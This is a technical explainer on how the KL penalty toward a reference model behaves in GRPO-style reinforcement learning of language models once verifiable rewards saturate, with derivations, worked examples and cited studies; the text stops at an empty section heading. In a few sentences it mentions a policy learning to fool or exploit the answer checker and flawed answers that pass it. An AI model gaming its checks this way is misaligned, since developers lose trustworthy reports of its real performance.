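# The KL penalty toward the reference model after task reward saturates

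## What is the KL penalty, and when has a reward saturated?

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes outputs to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Many developers add a second term to the training objective, the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the model moves away from a frozen copy of itself, usually taken when reinforcement learning began. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

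For most of training, the reward drives changes to the model and the penalty limits them. But a model can get so good at its training problems that every output earns the maximum reward, and then only the penalty still gives the optimiser a direction.

The model in training is the *policy*, π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. The frozen copy is the *reference model*, π_ref. Training maximises

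J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, the average E runs over prompts and over outputs sampled from the policy, and β is the KL coefficient, the number that sets the penalty's strength. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). At β = 0 only the expected reward is left, and nothing in the objective refers to the earlier model.

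In mathematics and coding, the reward is often *verifiable*, meaning a rule or test computes it, typically as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence from policy to reference, for one prompt, is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

summed over all outputs y. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy, after some training, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. A single term can be negative, as here, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match. The order matters too: measured from reference to policy, the same pair gives 0.51. In the usual order the policy's own probabilities do the weighting, so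 the cost falls mainly on outputs that the policy produces often and the reference model would produce rarely.

If the first output is the correct one, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.4. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, used β = 0.04. With that β and the KL divergence of 0.37, the penalty for the shift is 0.04 × 0.37, or about 0.015. So while there is still reward to gain, the penalty is small by comparison.

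Outputs run to hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), so there are too many possible outputs to sum over. Training code instead estimates the divergence from the tokens the policy sampled.

### Where the reward gradient comes from

The usual way to raise expected reward is the policy gradient:

∇E[r] = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The first factor, A, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the output scored than some baseline. The second is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that training reinforces outputs with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one, while an advantage near zero produces little update. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that subtracting a baseline makes the estimated gradient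 less noisy without changing its expected value.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs and scores each against the others:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If six of eight outputs are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the group contributes no reward gradient. With 0/1 rewards, this happens exactly when the outputs in a group are all correct or all wrong. Such a group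 is called a *zero-variance group*.

### Clipping is a different restraint

GRPO also inherits a restraint from PPO that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the objective for one output as

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ is the probability of the output under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, the policy that sampled the current batch. π_old lags a little behind the current policy and is not the reference model.

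In Lambert's account, ρ is 1 on the first gradient step for a batch because the two policies are still identical. Developers commonly take one to four steps before sampling a new batch and updating π_old. With ε = 0.2, the objective goes flat once a well-scored output has become 20% more likely, so no gradient raises its probability further. But clipping does not push it back down, and the next batch measures change from the new probability. A token that starts at 1% and gains a fifth in each of ten successive batches ends at about 6%, with every step inside the clip range. The KL penalty includes all of that drift because the reference model has not changed.

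In a zero-variance group, A = 0, so both arguments of the minimum are zero for any ρ. Clipping therefore has no effect, and only the KL term remains.

Some papers penalise KL divergence from the sampling policy instead of from a fixed reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in small experiments that train from scratch and so have no reference model. Its GRPO baseline got worse over training without this penalty. This is evidence for limiting step size, but it doesn't show whether a fixed reference helps.

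### Three situations called saturation

Researchers use "saturation" for at least three different states of a training run, and the reward gradient survives in one of them.

| Situation | Rewards in a group of eight | Advantages | Reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs correct | eight 1s | all zero | none |
| All outputs wrong | eight 0s | all zero | none |
| Average reward flat, groups mixed | e.g. six 1s, two 0s | +0.58 and −1.73 | present |

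*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a group saturated only when every output in it earns the maximum reward. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem saturated when the policy's success rate on it, p, is close to 1. Groups that meet the first definition become more common as p approaches 1. A group of 16 is all correct 44% of the time at p = 0.95 and about 85% of the time at p = 0.99. The reward gradient also shrinks, because its size scales with the standard deviation of the reward. For a 0/1 reward this is √(p(1−p)), which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.22 at p = 0.95 and 0.10 at p = 0.99.

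Reward saturation is common. Kim and colleagues sampled 128 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. All 128 answers were correct on 2,455 questions, and between one and seven were wrong on another 2,147. Ordinary reinforcement learning on those 2,147 questions raised the model's average score across five benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%.

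However, the gradient fades gradually. Yang and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight. GRPO still raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 35.8 to 38.7 over eight benchmarks, though the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained less than a point. This is probably because a model that solves a problem eight times out of eight can still have a success rate below 1, so a later group may include a wrong answer and therefore have a gradient.

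The arithmetic is the same when all outputs are wrong as when all are right, but the model is failing the task rather than saturating the reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired runs, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics that logged a reward of zero and a loss of exactly zero on roughly 70% of its steps. The run looked so unproductive that the team drafted an order to stop it. However, the mean reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and all the learning was happening on those steps.

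A count of zero-variance groups therefore cannot show by itself that a reward has saturated. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) reports a mathematics run in which 430 of 902 groups (47.7%) had identical rewards. But 41.6% of the training responses also hit the 1,024-token limit, so many of those groups may have failed because their responses were cut off. The mean reward within the zero-variance groups is easy to log and distinguishes saturation from uniform failure.

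In the remaining case, the average reward is flat but rewards still differ within groups. *Stable-Layers* (2026) applied GRPO to a model that separates images into layers. The average reward rose from about 0.70 to 0.83 in the first hundred steps and then stopped rising, but quality on held-out images kept improving, with faulty layers per image falling from about 1.65 to 0.4 over training. GRPO needs reward differences within a group, and those were still present. Validation performance can also level off while the gradient is still non-zero. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, trained a model to predict which side a given person would take in an online discussion. Validation accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in 150 steps and only to 25.4% in the next 150, yet about 40% of groups still had non-zero advantages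 at the end.

More gradient also does not necessarily end a plateau. *Why2Speak* (2026) sampled more outputs per prompt at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied. This cut the share of zero-variance groups from about 15 in 16 to about 3 in 16, but held-out performance stayed in the same range.

In the sense that matters for the KL penalty, reward saturation is the state in which nearly all sampled outputs earn the maximum reward and the reward gradient is close to zero. The papers by Yang and Kim use the term this way. Verma's usage is nearly the reverse, with "saturation" referring to mixed groups at a ceiling and "collapse" to zero-variance groups.

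The KL penalty remains when the advantage disappears. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got either right in all 512 attempts or wrong in all 512. On those problems the advantage disappeared and the KL term dominated the update.

### Where the penalty came from

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people compare short texts, trained a *reward model* to predict their choices, and then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 against the reward model's scores. Following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, they subtracted a penalty, β · log(π/π_ref), from each score. They gave three reasons for bringing the penalty into language-model training, and these had little to do with saturation. It works as an entropy bonus, which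 keeps outputs varied. It keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In tasks where the raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied the KL penalty at every token, using a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations as the reference. The penalty's stated aim was "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

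In both papers, the KL penalty protects against the errors a learned reward model makes on unfamiliar text. A rule that checks a final answer has no training data, so it doesn't have this weakness, although a policy may still find ways to exploit it. This difference explains much of the later disagreement.

*DeepSeekMath* then moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. When the penalty is in the reward, eight equally correct outputs get different totals, because each has drifted from the reference model by a different amount. Group scoring turns those differences into advantages, and dividing by the group's spread cancels β, so a tiny penalty produces advantages as large as a heavy one would. *ARES* (2025) argues for advantages without this division, on the related ground that a KL term in the reward inflates their variance. When the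 penalty is in the loss, the advantages of a saturated group are zero, and the penalty supplies a separate gradient whose size β controls.

### Anchor or disturbance

Researchers disagree about whether that remaining gradient is useful, and some have found it necessary. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this, though its authors suspect their task may be unusual. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty to preserve variety and limit overfitting to spurious rewards, but notes that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates.

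Others have found that the KL penalty hinders training. In an experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the penalty pulled the policy back until it nearly matched the reference model, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists several recipes that do well without the penalty and two that do well with it.

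*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, which makes both experiences possible. A policy that has learned to solve problems and one that has learned to fool the checker can be equally far from the reference model and incur the same penalty. The dispute is whether, once the task reward has saturated, a pull toward the reference model preserves behaviour the developers want to keep or only disturbs what the policy has already learned from the reward.

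## What does the penalty do when the reward gives no gradient?

When all the outputs in a GRPO group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Hu and colleagues prove in a short lemma that the reward part of the clipped objective is then 0 for every setting of the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. The KL term doesn't depend on the advantages, so the group's whole contribution to the update is −β · ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref), which moves the policy toward the reference model.

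The lemma applies only to the reward term, so other terms in the objective can still contribute a gradient, as the KL penalty does. Hu and colleagues add a bonus for correct outputs that differ from earlier ones, which supplies an advantage even when every output in a group is correct. They also set β to 0, so their runs do not test the KL penalty acting alone. Other recipes include an entropy bonus, or weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The KL penalty acts alone when a recipe has none of these.

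### How often the rewards are identical

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of eight has identical rewards with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The last column below assumes a batch of 128 prompts that all have the same success rate.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with identical rewards | Mixed groups in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 127 |
| 75% | 10% | 115 |
| 90% | 43% | 73 |
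| 95% | 66% | 43 |
| 99% | 92% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 1 |

Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the average success rate is a poor guide to how many groups have mixed rewards. A policy that solves every prompt 90% of the time gets identical rewards in 43% of its groups. A policy that always solves nine prompts in ten and never solves the tenth has the same average, but all of its groups have identical rewards.

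*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of prompts with only correct outputs kept rising during training. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, counted how many training steps received a reward gradient from each prompt. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1,023 MATH problems with groups of eight outputs. Each easy problem contributed to an average of 5.26 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for moderately hard problems and 2.14 for the hardest.

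### A prompt with two correct styles

Suppose a prompt has two correct outputs, written in different styles. The policy gives each output a score, or logit, z, and a softmax makes the probabilities proportional to e^z. The reference model gives each style a probability of 0.5. Training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, perhaps because the wrong answers it sampled early on were in the second style. Both styles now earn a reward of 1, so the reward gives no gradient and only the KL penalty still acts on the policy.

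For a softmax, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of output k is

∂KL/∂z_k = π_k · ( ln(π_k / π_ref,k) − KL )

The divergence here is 0.368 nats. Its gradient is 0.9 × (0.588 − 0.368), or about 0.20, on the first logit and 0.1 × (−1.609 − 0.368), or about −0.20, on the second, so lowering the first logit and raising the second reduces the divergence. With β = 0.001, the penalty's gradient on each logit is about 0.0002 in magnitude.

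If the reward instead gave 1 for the first style and 0 for the second, the expected reward would be π₁. Its gradient with respect to the first logit would be π₁(1 − π₁) = 0.09, about 450 times the penalty's. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which is 0.3 here, so its gradient would be 0.30, about 1,500 times the penalty's.

With plain gradient steps of size 1 on the logits, these ratios mean that the undivided reward would move the policy from 0.8 to 0.9 in about four steps, while the penalty would need about 1,900 steps to bring it back to 0.8. When the reward gives no gradient, the penalty dominates because nothing opposes it, but its gradient is still small.

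The force also depends on how far the policy has already moved:

| Policy's probability of the first style | KL divergence (nats) | KL gradient on the first logit | After multiplying by β = 0.001 | Gradient of a live reward, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.097 | 0.0001 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.0002 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
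| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.045 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

At a probability of 0.5, the policy matches the reference model and the penalty's gradient is zero, so the penalty acts only after something else has moved the policy. The gradient grows as the probability rises, peaks a little above 0.8, and then shrinks as the second style disappears. At 0.99 the divergence is the largest in the table, but the gradient is less than a quarter of its value at 0.9. A softmax responds weakly to changes in its logits when one option has nearly all the probability, so the penalty is slow to restore a style that the policy has almost stopped using.

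Saturation must be nearly complete before the penalty outweighs the reward on average. When seven of eight outputs are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, so a rare failure causes a strong update. For a policy choosing between one correct and one wrong output, GRPO's average gradient on the correct output's logit equals the average standard deviation of rewards within a group. At a 99% success rate this is 0.026, about 130 times the penalty's 0.0002, even though 92% of groups contribute no reward gradient. The two would be equal at a failure rate of about one in 13,000 outputs.

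The reward gradient raises the probability of correct outputs relative to wrong ones. If two styles are equally likely to be correct, it favours neither on average, though it may push toward one by chance in a given batch. The KL penalty is then the only steady push on style, even while some groups still contain both correct and wrong outputs.

### How a small force can become a large one

The penalty can pull the model toward the reference much more strongly if the code applies it in a different place, or after the optimiser rescales its gradient. Both effects below are derived from the formulas, not measured in training runs.

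As noted earlier, β cancels in an all-correct group if the code subtracts the penalty from each reward before GRPO normalises the group. To see why, write k_i for ln(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)), the log-ratio of output i. In an all-correct group the adjusted reward is 1 − βk_i, the group mean is 1 − βk̄, and the standard deviation is βs, where k̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the log-ratios. The advantage is then

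A_i = −β(k_i − k̄) / (βs) = −(k_i − k̄) / s

and β has cancelled. Take a group from the two-style policy with seven outputs in the first style and one in the second. With β = 0.001, the adjusted rewards are 0.9994 and 1.0016. After normalisation the advantages are −0.38 for each of the seven and +2.65 for the one. A group with seven wrong outputs and one correct output would get exactly the same numbers. A difference of 0.002 in reward now has the effect of a difference of 1.

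In large groups, the average force on the first logit is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.30. This equals GRPO's gradient for a reward that still varies within the group, and is about 1,500 times the force from the same penalty placed in the loss. The force also doesn't shrink near the reference model. At probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the log-ratios are tiny, but normalisation scales them up and the force is about 0.50. A policy taking finite steps would tend to overshoot the reference and swing back instead of settling.

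Some implementations add a small constant δ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The denominator is then βs + δ, so β approximately cancels only when βs is much larger than δ. In this example βs is about 0.0007, so a δ of 10⁻⁶ makes almost no difference, but a δ of 10⁻⁴ cuts the advantages by about 12%. If β were 10⁻⁵ and δ were 10⁻⁴, the advantages would fall to about 7% of what they would be without δ.

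When a group contains both correct and wrong outputs, the penalty hardly changes their ranking, because correctness changes the reward by 1 and the penalty changes it by only 0.002. When all eight outputs are correct, the advantages come from distance to the reference model instead, and they are similar in size to those in a group with seven correct outputs.

Two appendices contain related algebra. *ARES* compares a penalty in the reward with one in the loss, for advantages that subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Putting the penalty in the reward changes the variance of the advantages by

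(1 − 1/N) · ( κ²σ_K² − 2κ · Cov(S, K) )

where N is the group size, κ is the KL coefficient, S is the rest of the reward and K is the estimated KL divergence. In a saturated group S is constant, so the covariance is zero and all the remaining variance comes from the penalty. But the coefficient stays in the formula. Without the division, the advantages in the two-style example would typically be about 0.0007 in size instead of about 1. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem with their novelty bonus. If they added it before normalisation, any amount shared by the whole group would vanish with the mean, and the variation would alter the denominator. They add it afterwards.

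The second effect comes from Adam, the optimiser whose variant AdamW both *DAPO* and *ARES* use. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is another small stabilising constant. If a gradient keeps the same value g for long enough, m approaches g and √v approaches the size of g, so the step approaches the learning rate whatever g is. Multiplying the gradient by 0.001 shrinks the top and the bottom of the fraction equally.

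How long this takes depends on how quickly v decays. Under a common default, v keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. If the reward gradient vanishes and leaves a penalty gradient 1,000 times smaller, √v needs about 13,800 steps to shrink by the same factor. If v keeps 95% instead, √v needs about 270 steps. Hu and colleagues trained for 250 steps, during which √v would fall by only 12% under the default. Momentum also delays the penalty's effect. With the usual 90% retention for m, the remaining reward gradient outweighs the penalty for about 65 steps after the reward gradient vanishes.

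Other features of real training also limit the effect. A few mixed groups in each batch keep v large, so the whole batch has to be close to saturation for the effect to appear. The constant ε also limits Adam's step when gradients are very small. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a gradient of norm 0.1, spread evenly, is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per parameter. If it shrinks to a thousandth of that, it falls below the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, and Adam takes about a fifth of a full step. Sampled gradients are also noisy, and Adam magnifies the noise together with the pull. For short runs, the placement of the penalty is probably the bigger concern, since normalisation takes effect in the first saturated group.

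### Runs with no reward gradient

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests the lemma by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model, on the 190 MATH problems mentioned earlier, each of which the model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The paper calls this set Zero-Variance MATH. The standard setup used GRPO with groups of eight and β = 0.001. The paper compares the curves for KL divergence from the reference model, average advantage and accuracy with those from a run on ordinary MATH problems. Because the KL term dominated on the zero-variance problems, it concludes that such problems mainly constrain how far the policy moves and do little to improve its ability.

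The result agrees with the lemma, but it is weaker evidence about the penalty's pull toward the reference model. The policy starts equal to the reference model, where the penalty's gradient is zero, and the training problems provide almost no gradient to move it away. The penalty may therefore have been the largest term in the update and still have had no drift to correct. The training set also mixes solved and failed problems, so its curves do not isolate reward saturation.

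The average advantage is also not very sensitive, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the advantages in every group, including mixed ones, average to zero. The share of groups with non-zero advantages would be more informative. It could be above zero even on these problems, since a model that succeeds 512 times out of 512 could still fail about 0.6% of the time, and up to 5% of its groups of eight would then be mixed.

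In the same paper, the model was also trained on a single problem in each run. On three of the ten hard problems, the reward was 0.00 at both the start and the end. These runs had almost no reward gradient, and the model hardly changed. Its scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, were 63.6, 64.0 and 62.8, compared with 64.0 for the starting model. On another hard problem, the reward rose from 0.02 to 1.00, and the MATH-500 score fell to 48.0. These results match the prediction from the two-style example that the penalty has almost no effect until a reward has moved the policy.

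*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also supports this with an ablation of the loss used to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem. Without the policy-gradient term, training with only weight decay and the KL penalty had little effect on performance. Adding those two terms to the policy-gradient term made no significant difference either.

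Test performance also continued to improve after accuracy on the training problem had saturated. This is closer to the situation of interest because the policy had by then moved away from the reference model. The policy-gradient term accounted for most of the improvement, and an entropy bonus added a further 4.0 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 on AIME 2024, a competition test. In this setup, the KL penalty neither produced the late gains nor visibly prevented them.

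A small coefficient can still matter over a whole run, though. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a set of long interactive tasks, with β = 0.0001. Without the penalty, the policy's outputs lost their variety and training became unstable. By step 90 the gradient norm had reached 47,000, four orders of magnitude above every run that kept the penalty. The paper had only one run per variant, and the reward was part of the objective throughout, so the result does not measure the penalty acting alone. Even so, a weak pull in a consistent direction may limit slow drift that the reward does nothing to stop.

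An experiment has to let the policy drift from the reference model before it can show the penalty pulling the policy back after saturation. The Skywork experiment described earlier comes closer to doing this, since its penalty eventually pulled a trained policy almost back to the reference model.

### Discarded groups and shared parameters

Many recipes exclude saturated groups from the update. *DAPO* uses *dynamic sampling*: it samples more prompts than it needs, discards those whose outputs are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. *DAPO* argues that zero-advantage groups shrink the batch gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. Dynamic sampling was the last technique added, and it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest single gain in the sequence. It also requires extra generation. When Hu and colleagues ran *DAPO* as a baseline,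 it needed an average of 3.05 batches of generated outputs per training step.

Filtering out a group also removes the KL penalty on its prompt, because training code sums the KL term over the outputs in the batch. *DAPO* has no KL term, so this doesn't affect it. *ARES*, however, trains with a KL loss and drops prompts whose mean reward falls outside the range 0.01 to 0.99. Once the policy reliably solves a prompt in such a recipe, nothing in the objective directly keeps its answers to that prompt near the reference model.

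Filtering also changes the balance between the reward and KL terms. Suppose a batch of 128 groups contains 10 mixed ones. If the code averages over all 128, the reward gradient falls to about 8% of what a fully mixed batch would give. The KL term does not shrink this way because every group contributes to it. With β unchanged, the penalty therefore weighs about 13 times as much relative to the reward as it would in a fully mixed batch. Discarding the 118 saturated groups removes this increase. Developers who want to keep the penalty on solved prompts can leave those groups in the batch, but the shift in balance then remains.

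The lemma describes what one group contributes to the update. It does not say that the policy's behaviour on that prompt stays still, because every prompt uses the same parameters. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of output y to prompt x is approximately

Δ log π(y|x) ≈ learning rate × ∇log π(y|x) · g

where g is the combined gradient from all the prompts in the batch and the dot is an inner product. (This is for plain gradient steps; Adam would first rescale g.) Even if x itself adds nothing to g, its outputs become more or less likely whenever the other prompts' gradients overlap with its own.

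This overlap can be large. In the single-problem runs, training on one problem moved the MATH-500 score from 64.0 to between 48.0 and 72.0, depending on the problem. Chakma and colleagues compared the gradients of different problems, using only correct outputs. Gradients from easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as gradients from the hardest problems were. When they matched the number of correct outputs per problem, the ratio was about 1.5. Saturated problems are mostly easy, so updates from easy problems that still have mixed groups probably carry over to them.

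Updates from solved and unsolved prompts affect each other. When saturated groups stay in the batch, the penalty on them also affects the answers to unsolved prompts and can oppose changes the reward is still producing there. When filtering removes saturated groups, the reward gradient from unsolved prompts still changes the answers to solved ones, and the penalty can limit that drift only through the prompts that remain in the batch.

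## How far back toward the reference model does it pull?

Even with unlimited training, the KL penalty would not return a saturated policy all the way to the reference model. A full return would restore the reference model's wrong answers, and the reward would again push against them. The two terms balance at a particular policy, which can be written as a short formula when the reward is 0/1.

### The balance point

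*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the training objective for one prompt, using a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · ( ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

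The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, call Z intractable, because it sums over every possible output. With a 0/1 reward, though, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that Z depends on the reference model only through its success rate. If that rate is s, then Z = (1 − s) + s · exp(1/β), and the optimal policy's success rate μ satisfies

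μ/(1 − μ) = s/(1 − s) · exp(1/β)

The odds of success are the reference model's odds times exp(1/β). If the reference model solves a prompt 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. At β = 1, the odds rise to 0.68, a success rate of about 40%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the success rate is 99.98%.

| β | exp(1/β) | Success rate at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
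| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 | 1.607 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | approaching 1 | approaching 1.609 |

With β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula gives about one wrong output in 18 billion. But the effect of a given β varies by prompt, because it depends on how often the reference model succeeds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates that the optimal policy succeeds 90% of the time at β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if the reference model succeeds half the time.

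### What the penalty restores

All correct outputs earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number and leaves their ratios to one another as they were in the reference model. As β approaches zero, the probability of wrong outputs also approaches zero, and the optimum approaches the *filtered reference*, which is the reference model's distribution restricted to correct outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Infinitely many policies produce only correct outputs, and they all earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that, among these policies, the filtered reference has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

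The earlier two-style prompt had no wrong outputs. Suppose now that the reference model gives each correct style a probability of 0.1 and wrong answers a probability of 0.8. Its filtered reference is an even split between the two styles. The trained policy again uses the first style 90% of the time and the second 10%, so it is never wrong. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1), or 1.98 nats.

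For any policy that is never wrong, this distance splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −ln s + KL(π ‖ filtered reference)

Here the policy needed 1.61 nats of KL divergence to stop making mistakes. The other 0.37 nats came from favouring one correct style over the other, which earned no reward. The penalty pushes the policy to undo this second part.

If the reference model had given the two styles probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, the penalty would restore a ratio of three to one. It brings back the reference model's tendencies, good or bad, as long as the outputs still earn the reward. "Correct" here means only that the checker accepts the output, so the filtered reference includes any flawed answers that pass.

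The first part is 4.6 nats on a prompt that the reference model solves 1% of the time, 0.69 nats at 50%, and 0.01 nats at 99%. So on prompts that the reference model already solved almost every time, nearly all of the measured distance comes from changes that did not increase the reward.

The first part can also look negligible in a training log, because 1.61 nats spread over a 2,000-token answer is 0.0008 nats per token. A per-token KL close to zero therefore does not by itself mean that the policy has returned to the reference model's errors.

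The objective gives only a weak incentive to restore the ratio. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any policy falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). With β = 0.001, the policy that favours one style nine to one falls short by about 0.0004. One extra mistake in every 2,700 outputs would lower the objective by the same amount.

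### Why the errors mostly stay away

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this split to policies that still make mistakes. The KL divergence is then the sum of three terms:

- the divergence between the two models' success rates
- the divergence among correct outputs, multiplied by the policy's success rate
- the divergence among wrong outputs, multiplied by its failure rate

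Near saturation the third term almost vanishes, while the second keeps nearly its full weight.

The first term is the one that could bring errors back. Its pull on the policy's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) is

β · μ(1 − μ) · (policy's log-odds − reference model's log-odds)

The expected reward pushes the other way with a gradient of μ(1 − μ). Both gradients contain this factor, so both shrink as failures become rare. The reward's gradient is larger until the policy's log-odds exceed the reference model's by 1/β. With β = 0.001, that gap is 1,000, which no real policy would reach.

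The pull toward errors is also slow. With β = 0.001, a success rate of 99.9% and a reference success rate of 20%, it is about 0.000008. The pull toward an even mix of styles in the example is about 0.0002, roughly 24 times as strong. If nothing else interfered, the penalty would rebalance the styles of correct answers long before it restored a noticeable number of wrong ones.

Near saturation, the reward gradient is small on average but not zero. On a step with no mixed groups, the penalty can move the policy slightly toward errors with no reward gradient to oppose it. But mixed groups become more frequent as errors return. If the failure rate rises from one output in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a run with 128 groups of eight outputs per batch goes from about one mixed group every ten steps to about one per step.

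*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the expected GRPO update from mixed groups points in the same direction as the true reward gradient, and that its length depends on the success rate. At a 99% success rate, the GRPO update averaged over all groups of eight, mixed or not, is about 2.6 times as large as the true gradient, so it corrects errors more strongly than the true gradient would.

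Rad and colleagues model the balance between reward and penalty in continuous time. Without a penalty, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but never reaches zero. For each positive β, the failure rate settles at a single value between 0 and 1, regardless of where it starts. Their proof applies the penalty only to the overall success rate and assumes that the mix of correct answers stays fixed.

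In the same model, gradient steps on the reward work against rebalancing. Each solution method has its own logit, and a plain gradient step raises the logits of correct methods in proportion to how often the policy uses them, so the most common method gains on the others until it dominates. (This does not happen if the policy's style is independent of whether its answer is correct, because the reward then has no gradient on style.) *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove.

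This force weakens as failures become rarer, but the penalty's pull on style does not. For the nine-to-one policy with groups of eight and β = 0.001, the two are equal when about one output in 5,000 is wrong. The reward concentrates the policy further until failures are rarer than that, when the penalty starts to restore the other style. A run that looks saturated at 99% success still has a failure rate well above this threshold.

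### Dividing by the standard deviation

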